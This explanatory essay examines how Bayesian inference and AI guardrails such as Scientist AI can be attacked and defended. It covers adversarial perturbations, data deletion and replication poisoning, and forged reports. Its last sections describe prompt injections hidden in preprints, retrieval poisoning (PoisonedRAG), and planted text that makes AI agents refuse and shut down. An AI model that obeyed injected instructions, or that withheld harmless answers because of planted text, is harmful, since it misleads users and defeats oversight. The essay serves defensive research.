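The networks trained on 100,000 simulations per task, and the attacks altered 10,000 new observations. The tolerance ε ranged from 0.1 to 2 times the average standard deviation of the simulated data. It limits the change to the observation as a whole, so each value can change only slightly when the change is spread evenly. At a tolerance of 1, each of 50 infection counts changes by at most 0.14 standard deviations, and each of the 784 pixels of a digit by at most 0.04.

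On every task, the attack moved the posterior more than random noise of the same size did. On all but the linear task, the difference was several orders of magnitude. Stronger attacks made the networks' posteriors concentrate on the wrong parameters.

The successful attacks differed greatly between types of network trained on the same simulator, which suggests that they exploited each network's own errors. Some of the vulnerable observations were ordinary ones, from parameter regions with plenty of training data. This is a problem for the argument that a Predictor will be reliable on the queries it is likely to receive, because a network can be accurate on average in a region and still have narrow faults there that an attacker can find.

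The largest test used a simulator of the pyloric network, a small circuit of neurons in crabs. The simulator has three model neurons and 31 parameters. Gloeckler and colleagues ran 8 million simulations and kept the 750,000 that were biologically plausible, each with three voltage traces of 800 points. On unaltered traces, the posterior predictive samples matched the data closely. After small targeted changes to the traces, the samples no longer matched closely, and the inference network was overconfident.

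### Penalising sensitivity

One defence, adversarial training, attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the right answers for the altered observations. This is slow, because every training example needs its own attack. Gloeckler and colleagues avoided the attacks by using an approximation that holds when δ is small:

KL( q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ) ) ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the posterior responds to each part of the observation. In the instrument example it is a single number, the squared slope of the mean divided by the variance, which is 0.5 for the exact posterior and 800 for the faulty network. Multiplying these by ½ × 0.1² gives the earlier values of 0.0025 and 4.

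For an observation with many parts, the largest eigenvalue of F gives the network's sensitivity in its worst direction. Calculating it is expensive, so Gloeckler and colleagues penalised the trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue. Training then minimises

the average of −log q(θ | x) + β × trace(F)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards smoothness, and β sets the balance between them. The method estimates the trace from a few random draws and a running average over training steps. In a test on the digits, this took under two minutes, while computing the exact eigenvalue took five hours.

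Across the benchmark tasks, training took 60 seconds on average without a defence and 250 with the Fisher penalty. Adversarial training took 770 seconds, and TRADES, a related method that penalises the KL divergence between clean and attacked posteriors, took 2,790. All three defences made attacks much less effective, and the Fisher penalty did about as well as the other two. Averaging ten networks or adding random noise to the training data barely helped.

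The penalty also reduces accuracy, because it applies to correct responses to evidence as well as mistaken ones. In the instrument example, setting β to 0.5 lowers the best slope from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the variance from 1/2 to 2/3. For a reading of 3, the network would output a mean of 1 when the exact answer is 1.5. With a very large β, it would return the prior whatever the reading.

In the benchmarks, moderate values of β gave a large gain in robustness for a small loss of average accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly past a certain point. The penalised posteriors tended to be too broad, and they usually still covered the true parameters under fairly strong attacks. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the same trade-off for a simpler defence that alters the training data, where more robustness meant a larger loss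 of efficiency.

Scientists may prefer a posterior that errs towards caution, but it is less clear that penalizing a network's sensitivity to small changes would make a guardrail safer. The Scientist AI guardrail makes two harm estimates, and their contexts may differ only slightly. A network trained with the penalty might give nearly the same probability in both contexts and let a dangerous answer through. Developers would have to test for this before using such a penalty in a guardrail.

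### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Most later work has dealt with simulators that fail to match reality, rather than with attackers. Some of its methods may help against both.

One of them relies on a simple consequence of Bayes' rule. For the exact posterior,

p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x) = p(x)

The right-hand side does not depend on θ, so the left-hand side must be the same for every θ. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, put the network's posterior into this ratio and penalise the variance of its logarithm across values of θ. In the instrument example with x = 0.1, the variance is zero for the exact posterior and about 7.6 for the faulty network. The calculation doesn't require the true θ, so they can also train the network on real observations with unknown parameters.

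When the likelihood p(x | θ) is known, the exact posterior minimises this self-consistency loss, so adding the loss to training doesn't create a trade-off like the Fisher penalty's. Mishra and colleagues tested the loss on a ten-dimensional normal model with simulated data centred on 0. An ordinary network already failed on observations centred on 2. A network that also trained on 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 remained accurate even on observations centred beyond 3.

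The guarantee disappears if the network also has to learn the likelihood. A posterior that always equals the prior is consistent with a likelihood that is the same for every θ, but it ignores the observation. A general question-answering system would often have to learn the likelihood, since nobody can write it down for most everyday evidence. Mishra and colleagues still found that the loss improved robustness with learned likelihoods when they combined it with ordinary training on simulations.

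*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) models the gap between simulator and reality as extra noise. The method fits this noise to a set of real observations, then trains the posterior on simulations with the noise added. It finds the best correction within the chosen family of error models, but does not guarantee that the posterior covers the true parameter values. An attacker who supplied some of the real observations could also distort the error model.

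*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that changes the inference network's input and leaves the trained network unchanged. Many inference networks take a summary of a dataset, such as an average, as input, and a few extreme records can move that summary into a region that training did not cover. The method instead uses the summary whose typical data lie closest to the observed records, under a distance on which any single record has limited influence. Khoo and colleagues prove that the method is robust when some fraction of the records comes from an arbitrary source.

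In *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026) obtain a guarantee against outliers by giving extreme records less weight in the update. They point out that the Fisher penalty, self-consistency losses and learned error models have no such formal guarantee. In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) train against the worst case among distributions close to the simulated data. Their aim is to prevent overconfidence when simulations are scarce, though the method resembles a defence against attackers.

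Of all these methods, only the Fisher penalty comes with tests against an attacker who knows the network and searches for the most damaging small change. The tests of the newer methods cover accidental problems such as faulty simulators, unusual data, outliers and too few simulations. Gloeckler and colleagues found that random noise did orders of magnitude less damage than an attack of the same size, so good results on accidental problems are weak evidence of security against an attacker.

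The guarantees for arbitrary outliers also hold for malicious ones, if there are few enough of them, but they don't cover an attacker who changes every value slightly in a coordinated way. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) constructs a posterior that accounts for deliberate changes to the inputs and proves bounds on how well it performs on new data, but mainly for linear regression.

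### The dispute over Bayesian neural networks

The ideal system in the Scientist AI proposal averages over many theories, so one might hope it resists this kind of attack. The closest experiments use Bayesian neural networks, which have a posterior over their own weights and average the predictions of many sets of weights. An inference network instead has one set of weights and outputs a posterior.

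*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect these networks to be robust. Real images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible pixel values. Training determines how a network behaves within that slice but not how its output changes in directions that lead out of it, which are the directions attackers use. For every network whose output slopes upward in such a direction, another fits the data equally well and slopes downward. A Bayesian neural network averages over all these networks, so the slopes cancel and leave no gradient for an attacker to follow.

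Their proof requires infinitely wide networks, the exact posterior, and data that lie in a flat subspace. To test whether the effect holds in finite networks, they attacked classifiers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network withstood a PGD attack on 33% of images. A Bayesian network withstood it on 51% with variational inference, a fast approximation, and on 86% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that comes much closer to the exact posterior. The Bayesian networks also did better against an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

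In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind several such claims, including earlier results from the same group, and reached the opposite conclusion. The code applied softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, twice. Numerical overflow had set many gradients to zero, so the attack often had no direction to follow. The code also averaged the gradients of the individual networks, but following the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction gives a stronger attack.

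After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, accuracy under attack fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.2% for the HMC network and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference. They then trained their own networks and attacked them with PGD. An HMC network classified 0.6% of digits and 6.7% of clothing images correctly, while an ordinary network classified 1.1% and 8.0% correctly. All four results are below the 10% expected from random guessing.

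A Bayesian network might still be useful if it became more uncertain under attack, since the system could then refuse to answer. Feng and colleagues tested this with an attack that first makes the prediction wrong and then lowers the uncertainty. They scored detection on a scale where a perfect detector gets 87.5, a random one 50 and the worst possible one 12.5. On digits, HMC, the method closest to exact inference, scored 60, while three faster approximations scored between 18 and 27. On clothing, where the images are harder, HMC scored 41. HMC therefore detected attacks slightly better than chance on digits, but worse than chance on clothing.

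Feng and colleagues accept the theorem about infinitely wide networks and dispute only the claim that it protects real ones. On the digits, they allowed changes to each pixel three times as large as Bortolussi and colleagues did, but they found no significant advantage for Bayesian networks with smaller changes either. Bortolussi and colleagues' attack still averages separate gradients, so the 86% figure may partly reflect a weak attack. Their result without direct access to gradients is a better reply to Feng and colleagues, though numerical saturation could also hide small differences in the outputs.

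The evidence therefore favours Feng and colleagues for networks of practical size. Later work also treats robustness as something developers must add. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on attacked examples and includes Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack among its tests.

The failure of HMC matters for Scientist AI because HMC closely approximates the exact posterior over weights, so a lack of computation is unlikely to be the main cause. The more likely cause is that the prior over weights allows functions that behave badly away from the training data, and averaging them doesn't remove the bad behaviour. More computation brings a network closer to its posterior, but this helps little if that posterior is also fragile.

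### What the attacker needs, and when to use slower inference

The attacks tested by Gloeckler and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues use the network's internals to calculate gradients. If LawZero kept its weights secret, an attacker would have to work from outputs or from a surrogate network. Successful attacks differ from one network to another, which suggests that an attack designed on a surrogate may work poorly on the target, at least for small scientific networks.

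The attacker also has to know the original observation and control the values that reach the network. Each change is fitted to one observation, so it can't be chosen without knowing that observation. An attacker who has broken into the software that delivers sensor readings can alter each value precisely, but one who interferes with the sensor from outside has much less control, and any rounding or rescaling before the values reach the network may undo the change. With text, an attacker can't change a word by 0.04 standard deviations and has to search through alternative wordings.

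Contextualization may not help much here, because a tampered reading could enter the pipeline as a direct measurement and so be treated as fact. Recording that "sensor S reported X" would let the Predictor account for the possibility that the reading is false, but a change too small to look suspicious would probably still go undetected.

For high-stakes queries, the operator can check the network against slower inference. Importance sampling, for example, reweights each of the network's draws by p(x | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | x). Gloeckler and colleagues note that Dax and colleagues proposed this in 2022 to find and correct poor posteriors in astrophysics. In the instrument example, 10,000 draws from the faulty network would provide only about as much information as five from the exact posterior. That exposes the error but leaves too few useful draws to correct it, so the operator would have to run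 MCMC from the beginning.

Both methods need a likelihood that the operator can calculate. Without one, the operator could retrain the network for the specific observation. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) describes a way to do this by concentrating training on simulations that resemble the observation, though the method is meant for faulty simulators. The slower mode of Scientist AI, in which the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, is a weaker check because the same Predictor assigns all the probabilities.

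Using slow inference to check only some queries limits the extra computation. If slow inference takes 1,000 times as much computation as a single pass, using it on one query in 1,000 roughly doubles the total. The operator should choose queries whose answers affect important decisions, such as whether to shut down a power station. The network's confidence is a poor guide, since a successful attack can make it confident in a wrong answer.

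Slower inference, such as MCMC, removes only the error introduced by the network. In the epidemic model, the altered observation had also shifted the exact posterior, and MCMC accurately returned that shifted posterior.

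## Deleted, repeated and extreme records that move the exact posterior

An attacker can move the exact posterior without falsifying a single record. Suppose a hospital will adopt a treatment if its expected success rate is at least 0.6. The hospital starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely, and has the records of 20 patients, with 13 successes and 7 failures. For s successes and f failures the posterior mean is

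(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

This gives 14/22 ≈ 0.636, so the hospital adopts the treatment. If a competitor gets three successes removed from the file, the mean falls to 11/19 ≈ 0.579 and the hospital rejects it. The 17 remaining records are all true, and the calculation is exact both times.

Checking the records one by one would find nothing wrong. Contextualization doesn't help either, because it determines how the pipeline stores a claim, and the three missing claims never reach the pipeline. The attacker doesn't need to break into a database. A company that runs 20 trials and publishes 17 has the same effect on anyone who reads the literature.

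### The weighted posterior

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, describe this kind of tampering by giving each record a weight. Record i has weight w_i = 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if the attacker leaves it alone, and k if the altered dataset contains k copies of it. The posterior is then

π_w(θ | X) ∝ π(θ) × p(X_1 | θ)^(w_1) × … × p(X_n | θ)^(w_n)

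where π(θ) is the prior and p(X_i | θ) is the likelihood of record i. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary Bayes' rule. The attacker wants to avoid detection and so works within two limits. The total number of changes, |w_1 − 1| + … + |w_n − 1|, can be at most B, and no record can appear more than L times.

In the hospital example, deleting two successes leaves the mean at exactly 0.6, so an attacker who only deletes needs B = 3. Copying two failures lowers the mean to 14/24 ≈ 0.583, so B = 2 is enough if L is at least 2. Copies are easier to notice than deletions, but removing duplicates is a weak defence. Carreau and colleagues point out that the defender would also lose the genuine duplicates that real datasets contain, and that the attacker can switch to deletions.

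### Steering a whole posterior

The attacker in the 2025 paper chooses an entire target posterior π_A and looks for the weights that minimise KL(π_A ‖ π_w) within the two limits. Roughly, the attacker deletes records that fit the current posterior better than the target and copies records that fit the target better. The attacker needs only samples from the posterior, so the method works on any model that the defender can fit with MCMC.

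Specifying the whole posterior lets an attacker be discreet. Carreau and colleagues tested this on 404 records of Boston house prices, using a regression with 13 explanatory variables. Their attacker wanted to make the number of rooms look irrelevant to price without changing any other conclusion. With 30 changes, about 7% of the data, the estimated effect of rooms fell from 3.2 to 0.8, while the estimate for the age of the house hardly moved. The deleted records were mostly expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. When 12% of the records were changed, the posterior for the effect of rooms was concentrated near zero.

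Another of their results needed far fewer changes. A trial in Mexico had randomly assigned 16,560 businesses to have access to microcredit or not. The posterior mean for the effect of access on profit was −4.71, with a 95% interval that just included zero. After 20 changes, the mean was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker who had seen no reason to expand the programme would now see one.

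To do this with 0.12% of the records, the attacker must have used businesses with enormous gains or losses. With so much data and a weak prior, the posterior mean is close to the difference between the two groups' average profits. If the groups were about equal in size, each had some 8,280 businesses, and moving the difference by 11 required a total change of about 91,000. Spread over 20 records, that is about 4,550 each, nearly a thousand times the original estimate of the effect. Carreau and colleagues likewise found in simulations that outliers matter a great deal and that noisy datasets are easier to manipulate.

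### Steering a few averages or one decision

Most attackers care about only part of the posterior. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026), the attacker can target just a few posterior averages by minimising the sum of squared differences between those averages and their desired values, under the same limits B and L.

Targeting only one posterior average can take fewer changes, because none of them go toward keeping the rest of the posterior in place. Naveiro and colleagues simulated 200 records with two explanatory variables that had a correlation of 0.8. Such data determine the combined effect of the two variables much better than their separate effects, so the posterior forms a long, narrow ridge. Moving the posterior along this ridge takes fewer changes than moving it off the ridge. The attacker wanted to lower the average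 of the first effect from about 2 to 0. With 100 changes, an attacker who targeted only that average reached 0, but the second effect also moved, from about −0.8 to 0.7. An attacker who also tried to preserve the rest of the posterior lowered the first effect only to about 0.5. When the correlation was 0.2, the two attackers did equally well, so the advantage of the narrower goal depends on the shape of the posterior.

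The attacker can also change how uncertain the posterior is. In the same simulated data, Naveiro and colleagues increased the variance of the first effect more than tenfold while keeping its mean close to the original value. This attack would suit someone who wants a regulator to conclude that the evidence is too weak to act on.

One experiment on a version of this problem used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. In the original data, frequently flooded land had more zinc, with an estimated effect of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A developer who wants to build there would prefer that link to disappear. Deleting 20 samples reduced the estimate to 0.05 and widened the interval to between −0.21 and 0.30. The deleted sites lay all along the river, on both kinds of land, and were not just the obvious outliers. A simpler attack that deleted the 20 sites most strongly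 supporting the link was clearly less effective. A defender who looks only for missing extremes could therefore overlook the more effective attack.

A decision is often even easier to attack. Someone who maximises expected utility chooses between two actions by the sign of the posterior expected difference in their utilities, so the attacker only has to push that one number past zero to change the choice.

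Naveiro and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across the 85 counties of Minnesota. A regulator has to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs remedial work costing 2,000. With the full data, the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so the regulator orders the work. The attacker may delete only homes outside Lake County. Deleting seven of them, in five other counties, lowers the expected health cost to 1,976, and the regulator does nothing. The deletions affect Lake County because the model estimates all the counties together, using data from each to inform the estimates for the others. This improves estimates when nobody has tampered with the data, especially for counties with few homes, but protecting only Lake County's records would not prevent the attack.

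| Data | Records | Changes | Original result | Result after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 404 | 30 | Effect of rooms 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Mexican microcredit | 16,560 | 20 | Effect on profit −4.71 | 6.28 |
| Meuse soil | 152 | 20 | Effect of flooding 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Minnesota radon | 919 | 7 | Expected health cost 2,188 | 1,976, below the cost of remedial work |

The percentage of altered records is a poor guide to how hard an attack is. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was fairly close, and a home with an expected health cost of 10,000 would have been much harder to attack. The Scientist AI guardrail also compares an estimate with a threshold, so anyone who can influence the evidence would naturally target its close calls.

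### What the attacker has to know

All these results assume a white-box attacker. Naveiro and colleagues give the attacker the complete dataset, the prior, the likelihood and, for attacks on decisions, the defender's utility function. The attacker also intercepts the data before the defender sees them and can delete any record the rules allow. The results therefore show how fragile a conclusion is against a fully informed opponent, but not how often a real outsider would succeed.

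With plenty of data, a guess at the prior may be good enough for the attacker. Carreau and colleagues repeated the Boston attack with a different prior and found that the attacker chose similar records. Being able to recalculate the posterior after each change matters more. On the Meuse data, a quick method that ranked the records once and then changed the top ones never reached its target, even with 40 deletions, because the ranking went out of date as the posterior moved. The better methods need fresh posterior draws at every step, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

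An outsider would find it very hard to meet these conditions for the training data of a general question-answering system, because nobody outside the developer can see all of it. The conditions are more realistic when the scaffold answers a question from a small public database. The attacker can read the same records as the system and might be able to get a few of them withdrawn, but would still have to guess how the Predictor weighs them.

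### One extreme record

Some attackers can add or alter a record instead of deleting one. Under a standard likelihood, one such record can move the posterior as far as the attacker likes.

Suppose an instrument measures a temperature 20 times with normal noise of standard deviation 1, and the prior is flat. The posterior mean is the average of the readings, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√20 ≈ 0.22 whatever the readings are. Nineteen readings are close to 10, and an attacker changes the twentieth to 1,000. The system then reports a temperature of about 59.5, give or take 0.22, though no reading is near that value. Changing the reading to 1,000,000 would move the mean to about 50,000.

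This happens because the normal likelihood gives large errors almost no probability. If the true temperature were 10, a reading of 1,000 would be 990 standard deviations out, so the posterior shifts toward that reading, which reduces its error but leaves the other 19 readings with errors of about 50. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) describes a more general form of this weakness, in which one corrupted record can make the posterior concentrate arbitrarily far from the truth when the model doesn't match the process that produced the data.

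*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) defines the posterior breakdown point as the smallest fraction of records that an attacker must alter to move the posterior arbitrarily far. In the thermometer example, it is 1/20. A higher breakdown point is better, and it depends on both the prior and how the method penalises errors.

Networks that learn the likelihood from simulations have the same problem. Bharti and colleagues study the posterior influence function, the rate at which the posterior density changes as a tiny share of the data moves to a chosen value. They prove that when a defender uses a learned likelihood in ordinary Bayes' rule, this influence has no upper limit, under a mild condition that mainly ensures the function is well defined.

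### Limiting the influence of a record

Generalised Bayesian methods replace the likelihood with a loss that grows less steeply. The generalised posterior is

π(θ | X) ∝ π(θ) × exp(−β n × loss(θ, X))

where n is the number of records and β sets how strongly the data count against the prior. Taking the average negative log-likelihood as the loss, with β = 1, gives back ordinary Bayes. Bharti and colleagues use a loss based on the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood as the data vary, and multiply each record's contribution by a weight that shrinks with distance from the bulk of the data. In a common version the contribution shrinks as 1 / (1 + d²), where d is the distance in standard deviations. The reading of 1,000 then counts about a millionth as much as a typical one, and the posterior stays close to 10.

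They prove that the influence of contamination is bounded if the weight shrinks fast enough to offset the growth of the slope and curvature. For a faster version with normal priors, they also prove that the KL divergence between the old and new posteriors stays below a fixed limit, whichever single record an attacker replaces and whatever value the attacker gives it. But a finite limit can still be large. At a KL divergence of 2, Pinsker's inequality does not limit how far the probability of a statement can move between 0 and 1.

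In one test, Bharti and colleagues drew 100 observations from a four-parameter distribution and moved about 10% of them far to one side. Over 20 repetitions, the 95% credible regions from the ordinary learned-likelihood method never contained the true parameters. The regions from both robust methods always did, which suggests these regions were slightly too wide. The more flexible robust method took 163 seconds per dataset, compared with 36 for the ordinary method. The faster one took 5 seconds but needed about twice as much training time.

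These methods work badly when the likelihood has several well-separated peaks. They also assume continuous data, so a question-answering system that reads text would need a different method for most of its evidence. Even when nobody has tampered with the data, these methods can discount evidence that matters. If the instrument is a smoke detector and the reading of 1,000 is genuine, they almost ignore the most important record.

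### Bad records that look ordinary

A bound on the influence function covers only a vanishingly small amount of contamination. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara, 2026) points out this limitation and studies datasets in which a fixed share of the records, anything below half, comes from an unknown source. Modelling the bad records directly is hard because they are by definition the ones nobody anticipated. The paper's method, Hölder–Bayes, instead estimates the share of bad records, ε, together with θ, based on how much of the data the model can account for. It then flags that share of the records, starting with those that fit worst.

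They prove that its influence function is bounded too. A further theorem shows that what matters is how plausible the bad records look, as well as how many there are. Let ε₀ be the true share of bad records, and let ρ be the average over the bad records of p_θ(x)^γ, the model's density raised to a chosen positive power. If the loss is curved enough near its minimum, then with unlimited data the squared distance between the best-fitting values of θ and ε and the true ones is at most a constant times

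ε₀ × ρ

Bad records in regions where the model assigns very low probability have a ρ near zero, so even a large share of them does little damage. If an attacker makes the records look plausible, ρ is large and the bound is very weak.

The same quantity determines whether the method notices the attack. For one standard choice of loss, with the correct θ and plenty of data, the estimated share of bad records is

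ε₀ × (1 − ρ / C)

where C is the average of p_θ(x)^γ over genuine records. Take a normal model with standard deviation 1, set γ = 1, and let 20% of the records be forgeries with the same spread as the genuine ones. If the forgeries centre five standard deviations away from the genuine data, the formula gives 20.0%, which is almost exactly right. If they centre only one standard deviation away, it gives 4.4%.

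Bounded influence should therefore help most against attacks that rely on outliers, such as the one on the microcredit data. It would do little for the hospital, because the remaining ten successes and seven failures look ordinary.

### Modelling the attacker

The defender can instead include the attacker in the model. The exact posterior for the hospital was wrong only because the model assumed that every patient's record had reached the file. Suppose the hospital considers two possibilities equally likely in advance. Either nobody interfered with the 17 records, or there were 20 records and somebody removed three successes. Under a uniform prior, every number of successes from 0 to n is equally likely, so the file has probability 1/18 if nobody interfered and 1/21 if somebody did. The hospital should now give a 54% probability to no interference and 46% to interference, and its estimate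 becomes

0.54 × 0.579 + 0.46 × 0.636 ≈ 0.605

This is above 0.6, so the hospital adopts the treatment after all.

But suppose the hospital is wrong about who tampered with the file. There were really 10 successes and 10 failures, and the treatment's manufacturer removed three failures, so the file again contains 10 successes and 7 failures. The full records would have given an estimate of 0.5. The tampering alone raises it to 0.579, which is still too low for adoption. But when the hospital corrects for tampering by a competitor, the estimate rises to 0.605, which is high enough.

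Researchers have worked out this approach most fully for attacks on single observations. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* represents the attacker as a probability P(x′ | x) that a genuine observation x arrives as x′. One defence works when the system answers, by averaging over the possible originals:

P(y | x′) = sum over x of P(y | x) × P(x | x′), with P(x | x′) ∝ P(x′ | x) × P(x)

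The simplest form of this defence requires the defender to keep the whole training set available and compare every new observation with all of it. The defender also has to evaluate P(x′ | x), which has no formula for many attacks that search step by step for the best change. The other defence, adversarial training with a randomised attacker, does not slow down answering.

On handwritten digits, an undefended Bayesian network's accuracy fell from 96% to 6% under a 50-step PGD attack. The better of two versions of averaging over originals scored 81% under attack, but only 89% on clean images. Training on a random mixture of attacks gave 70% accuracy under attack and 97% on clean images.

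In the same experiments, a network given conventional adversarial training against a fixed one-step attack classified 44% of images correctly against a one-step attack but only 14% against the 50-step one. Adding randomness to the simulated one-step attacker raised these figures to 81% and 67%. A defender who is unsure about the attacker therefore does better to train against a range of attacks than against a single best guess, although the mixture that did well included PGD itself.

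These defences assume clean training data and protect only the observation that arrives with a question. Naveiro and colleagues describe extending them to poisoned datasets as the natural next step, but this will be much harder to compute. There are about 10^17 ways to choose seven homes out of 919, and a defender who sees only the other 912 would also have to consider what the missing readings might have been.

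Scientist AI could in principle learn a model of the attacker from data, because its Predictor averages over many theories, some of which could describe how records get lost or suppressed. But it would need evidence about that process, such as a register of the trials companies began, to tell a file missing three successes from a complete one.

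## False reports and planted documents

Outsiders can often add records even when they can't delete them. Publishing a web page costs almost nothing, and a question-answering system that reads the web may retrieve the page while answering or train on it in its next training run. The damage depends on how the system treats reports from people who may be lying.

### Ten reports from one source

The careless neighbour in the lawn example made honest mistakes. Suppose instead that a source reports on whether a town's water is contaminated, and call that statement X. With probability 0.1 the source is hostile and says X whatever the truth. Otherwise it is honest and right 95% of the time. The probability that it says X is then

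0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955 if X is true, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145 if X is false

One report therefore multiplies the odds of X by 0.955 / 0.145 ≈ 6.6. If the prior probability of contamination was 0.1%, it is now about 0.65%.

Now suppose the same source reports X ten times, and that an honest source's errors are independent. The ten reports together multiply the odds by

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95^10) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05^10) ≈ 6.4

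Ten reports from the same source that the water is contaminated are slightly weaker evidence than one. If the water is contaminated, an honest source has a 40% chance of getting it wrong at least once in ten reports, while a hostile source reports contamination every time. No number of reports can multiply the odds of contamination by more than 10, because there is a 0.1 probability that the source is hostile and would send them all even if the water were not contaminated.

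A reasoner who treats the ten reports as coming from ten separate sources, each with its own 10% chance of being hostile, multiplies the odds of contamination by 6.6 ten times, or by about 150 million. By adding nine web pages to the first, the attacker has raised the reasoner's probability of contamination from 1 in 1,000 to more than 99.999%.

The strength of agreeing documents as evidence depends on how many authors could have lied independently. If there is a probability h that one hostile author controls a whole set of documents and would write them whether or not X is true, the set can't multiply the odds of X by more than 1/h. The agreement of ten independent sources would multiply the odds by about 150 million, but a 1% chance that one attacker runs them all reduces that to about 63. Three sources that are certainly under separate control would multiply the odds by about 286, so a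 few independent sources can be stronger evidence than any number of possibly linked ones.

A source's track record helps to estimate h only if hostile sources behave differently from honest ones on questions that somebody can check. Suppose a hostile source would be right on only half of such questions. Ten correct answers then lower the probability that the source is hostile from 10% to about 0.02%. But if a hostile source would imitate an honest one until it lies about the water, the ten correct answers leave the probability at 10%.

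### What contextualization has to get right

Contextualization puts evidence into the form this calculation needs, keeping the author, venue and date of each claim. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection against poisoning, but they base that expectation on the architecture and report no experiment.

Recording a statement as a claim does less damage than recording it as a fact, but the Predictor also needs the right rival explanations for the claim. The design guarantees only the explanation "X is true" and leaves any others to the Explainer. If ten pages all claim X, nothing makes the Explainer propose that one person wrote them all. If it never does, the truth of X may be the only shared cause available to explain why the pages agree.

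Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to dominate the posterior because a single fact can explain claims from many sources. A single coordinated campaign can also explain many claims, so the system has to distinguish independent agreement from coordination. The recorded metadata only partly help with this because one person can own ten domain names, though provenance checks may reveal some of these links.

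The claim of partial protection does not cover attacks on the contextualization software, and these could be very damaging. The formal model assumes that every observation in the dataset is true. If the software records someone's claim of X as a direct measurement, the exact posterior probability of X is 1, and no number of contrary reports can lower it. Suppose the software makes this mistake with one claim in 10,000, independently each time. An attacker who publishes 20,000 differently worded versions of a claim then has an 86% chance of getting at least one recorded as a measurement. Crediting a claim to the wrong source is a milder error, but it can still give an unknown website the reliability of a health ministry, for example.

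The claim also excludes attacks that systematically shift the training distribution. The Predictor has to learn which sources are reliable from data those sources help supply. An attacker with enough pages can make them confirm one another and keep them accurate on ordinary subjects, so that the whole group looks trustworthy before a false claim is added. Giving less weight to individual claims doesn't solve this, because the attack has changed how much weight the Predictor gives to claims from these pages.

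### Instructions hidden in evidence

A planted document can also contain instructions for the AI that reads it. FirstPrinciples describes researchers who hid text in their preprints, in white or microscopic type, asking any AI reviewer for a positive review. Some defended this as a safeguard against reviewers who rely on language models, and others withdrew their papers. In *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the security writer Schneier notes a similar case in a legal document.

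A language model receives its instructions and its evidence in the same stream of text, so it may obey a sentence in the evidence as if it were an instruction. Contextualization separates the two, so the Predictor would treat a request hidden in a preprint as something the authors wrote. The request might lower the probability it assigns to the paper's main result, since authors who trust their result have less reason to hide such a request.

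This is a better defence than asking a model to ignore suspicious instructions, but it protects only the Predictor. Developers must first turn the raw page into a contextualized record. If they use an ordinary language model for that step, a hidden instruction on the page could lead the model to record a claim as a measurement. A scaffold that uses a language model to choose its searches would have the same weakness.

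Planted text can also stop a system from working without taking control of it. Schneier cites researchers at the security company Tracebit who placed requests for forbidden material next to stored passwords and keys, which often made attacking AI agents shut down. Someone could try something similar against the Scientist AI guardrail by planting documents that make a harmless answer look dangerous to release. The guardrail would then withhold the answer even though the Predictor had followed no instruction.

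### Documents retrieved at answering time

Most measurements of planted evidence come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a database or the web and passes what it finds to a language model along with the question. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an early attack. The attacker picked a question and a false answer, then added five texts for that question to a database of millions of texts. The model gave the false answer 90% of the time, and the defences the researchers tried were insufficient.

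Five planted texts among millions can affect an answer because the language model reads only the few texts that the search returns, and the attacker writes the planted texts so that the search will return them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

Retrieval attacks work partly because a statement in a model's context can override what the model learned in training. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), a false statement in the context cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell when the added statement was true, and even when it was the model's own earlier answer, so some of the loss comes from distraction rather than accepting the falsehood.

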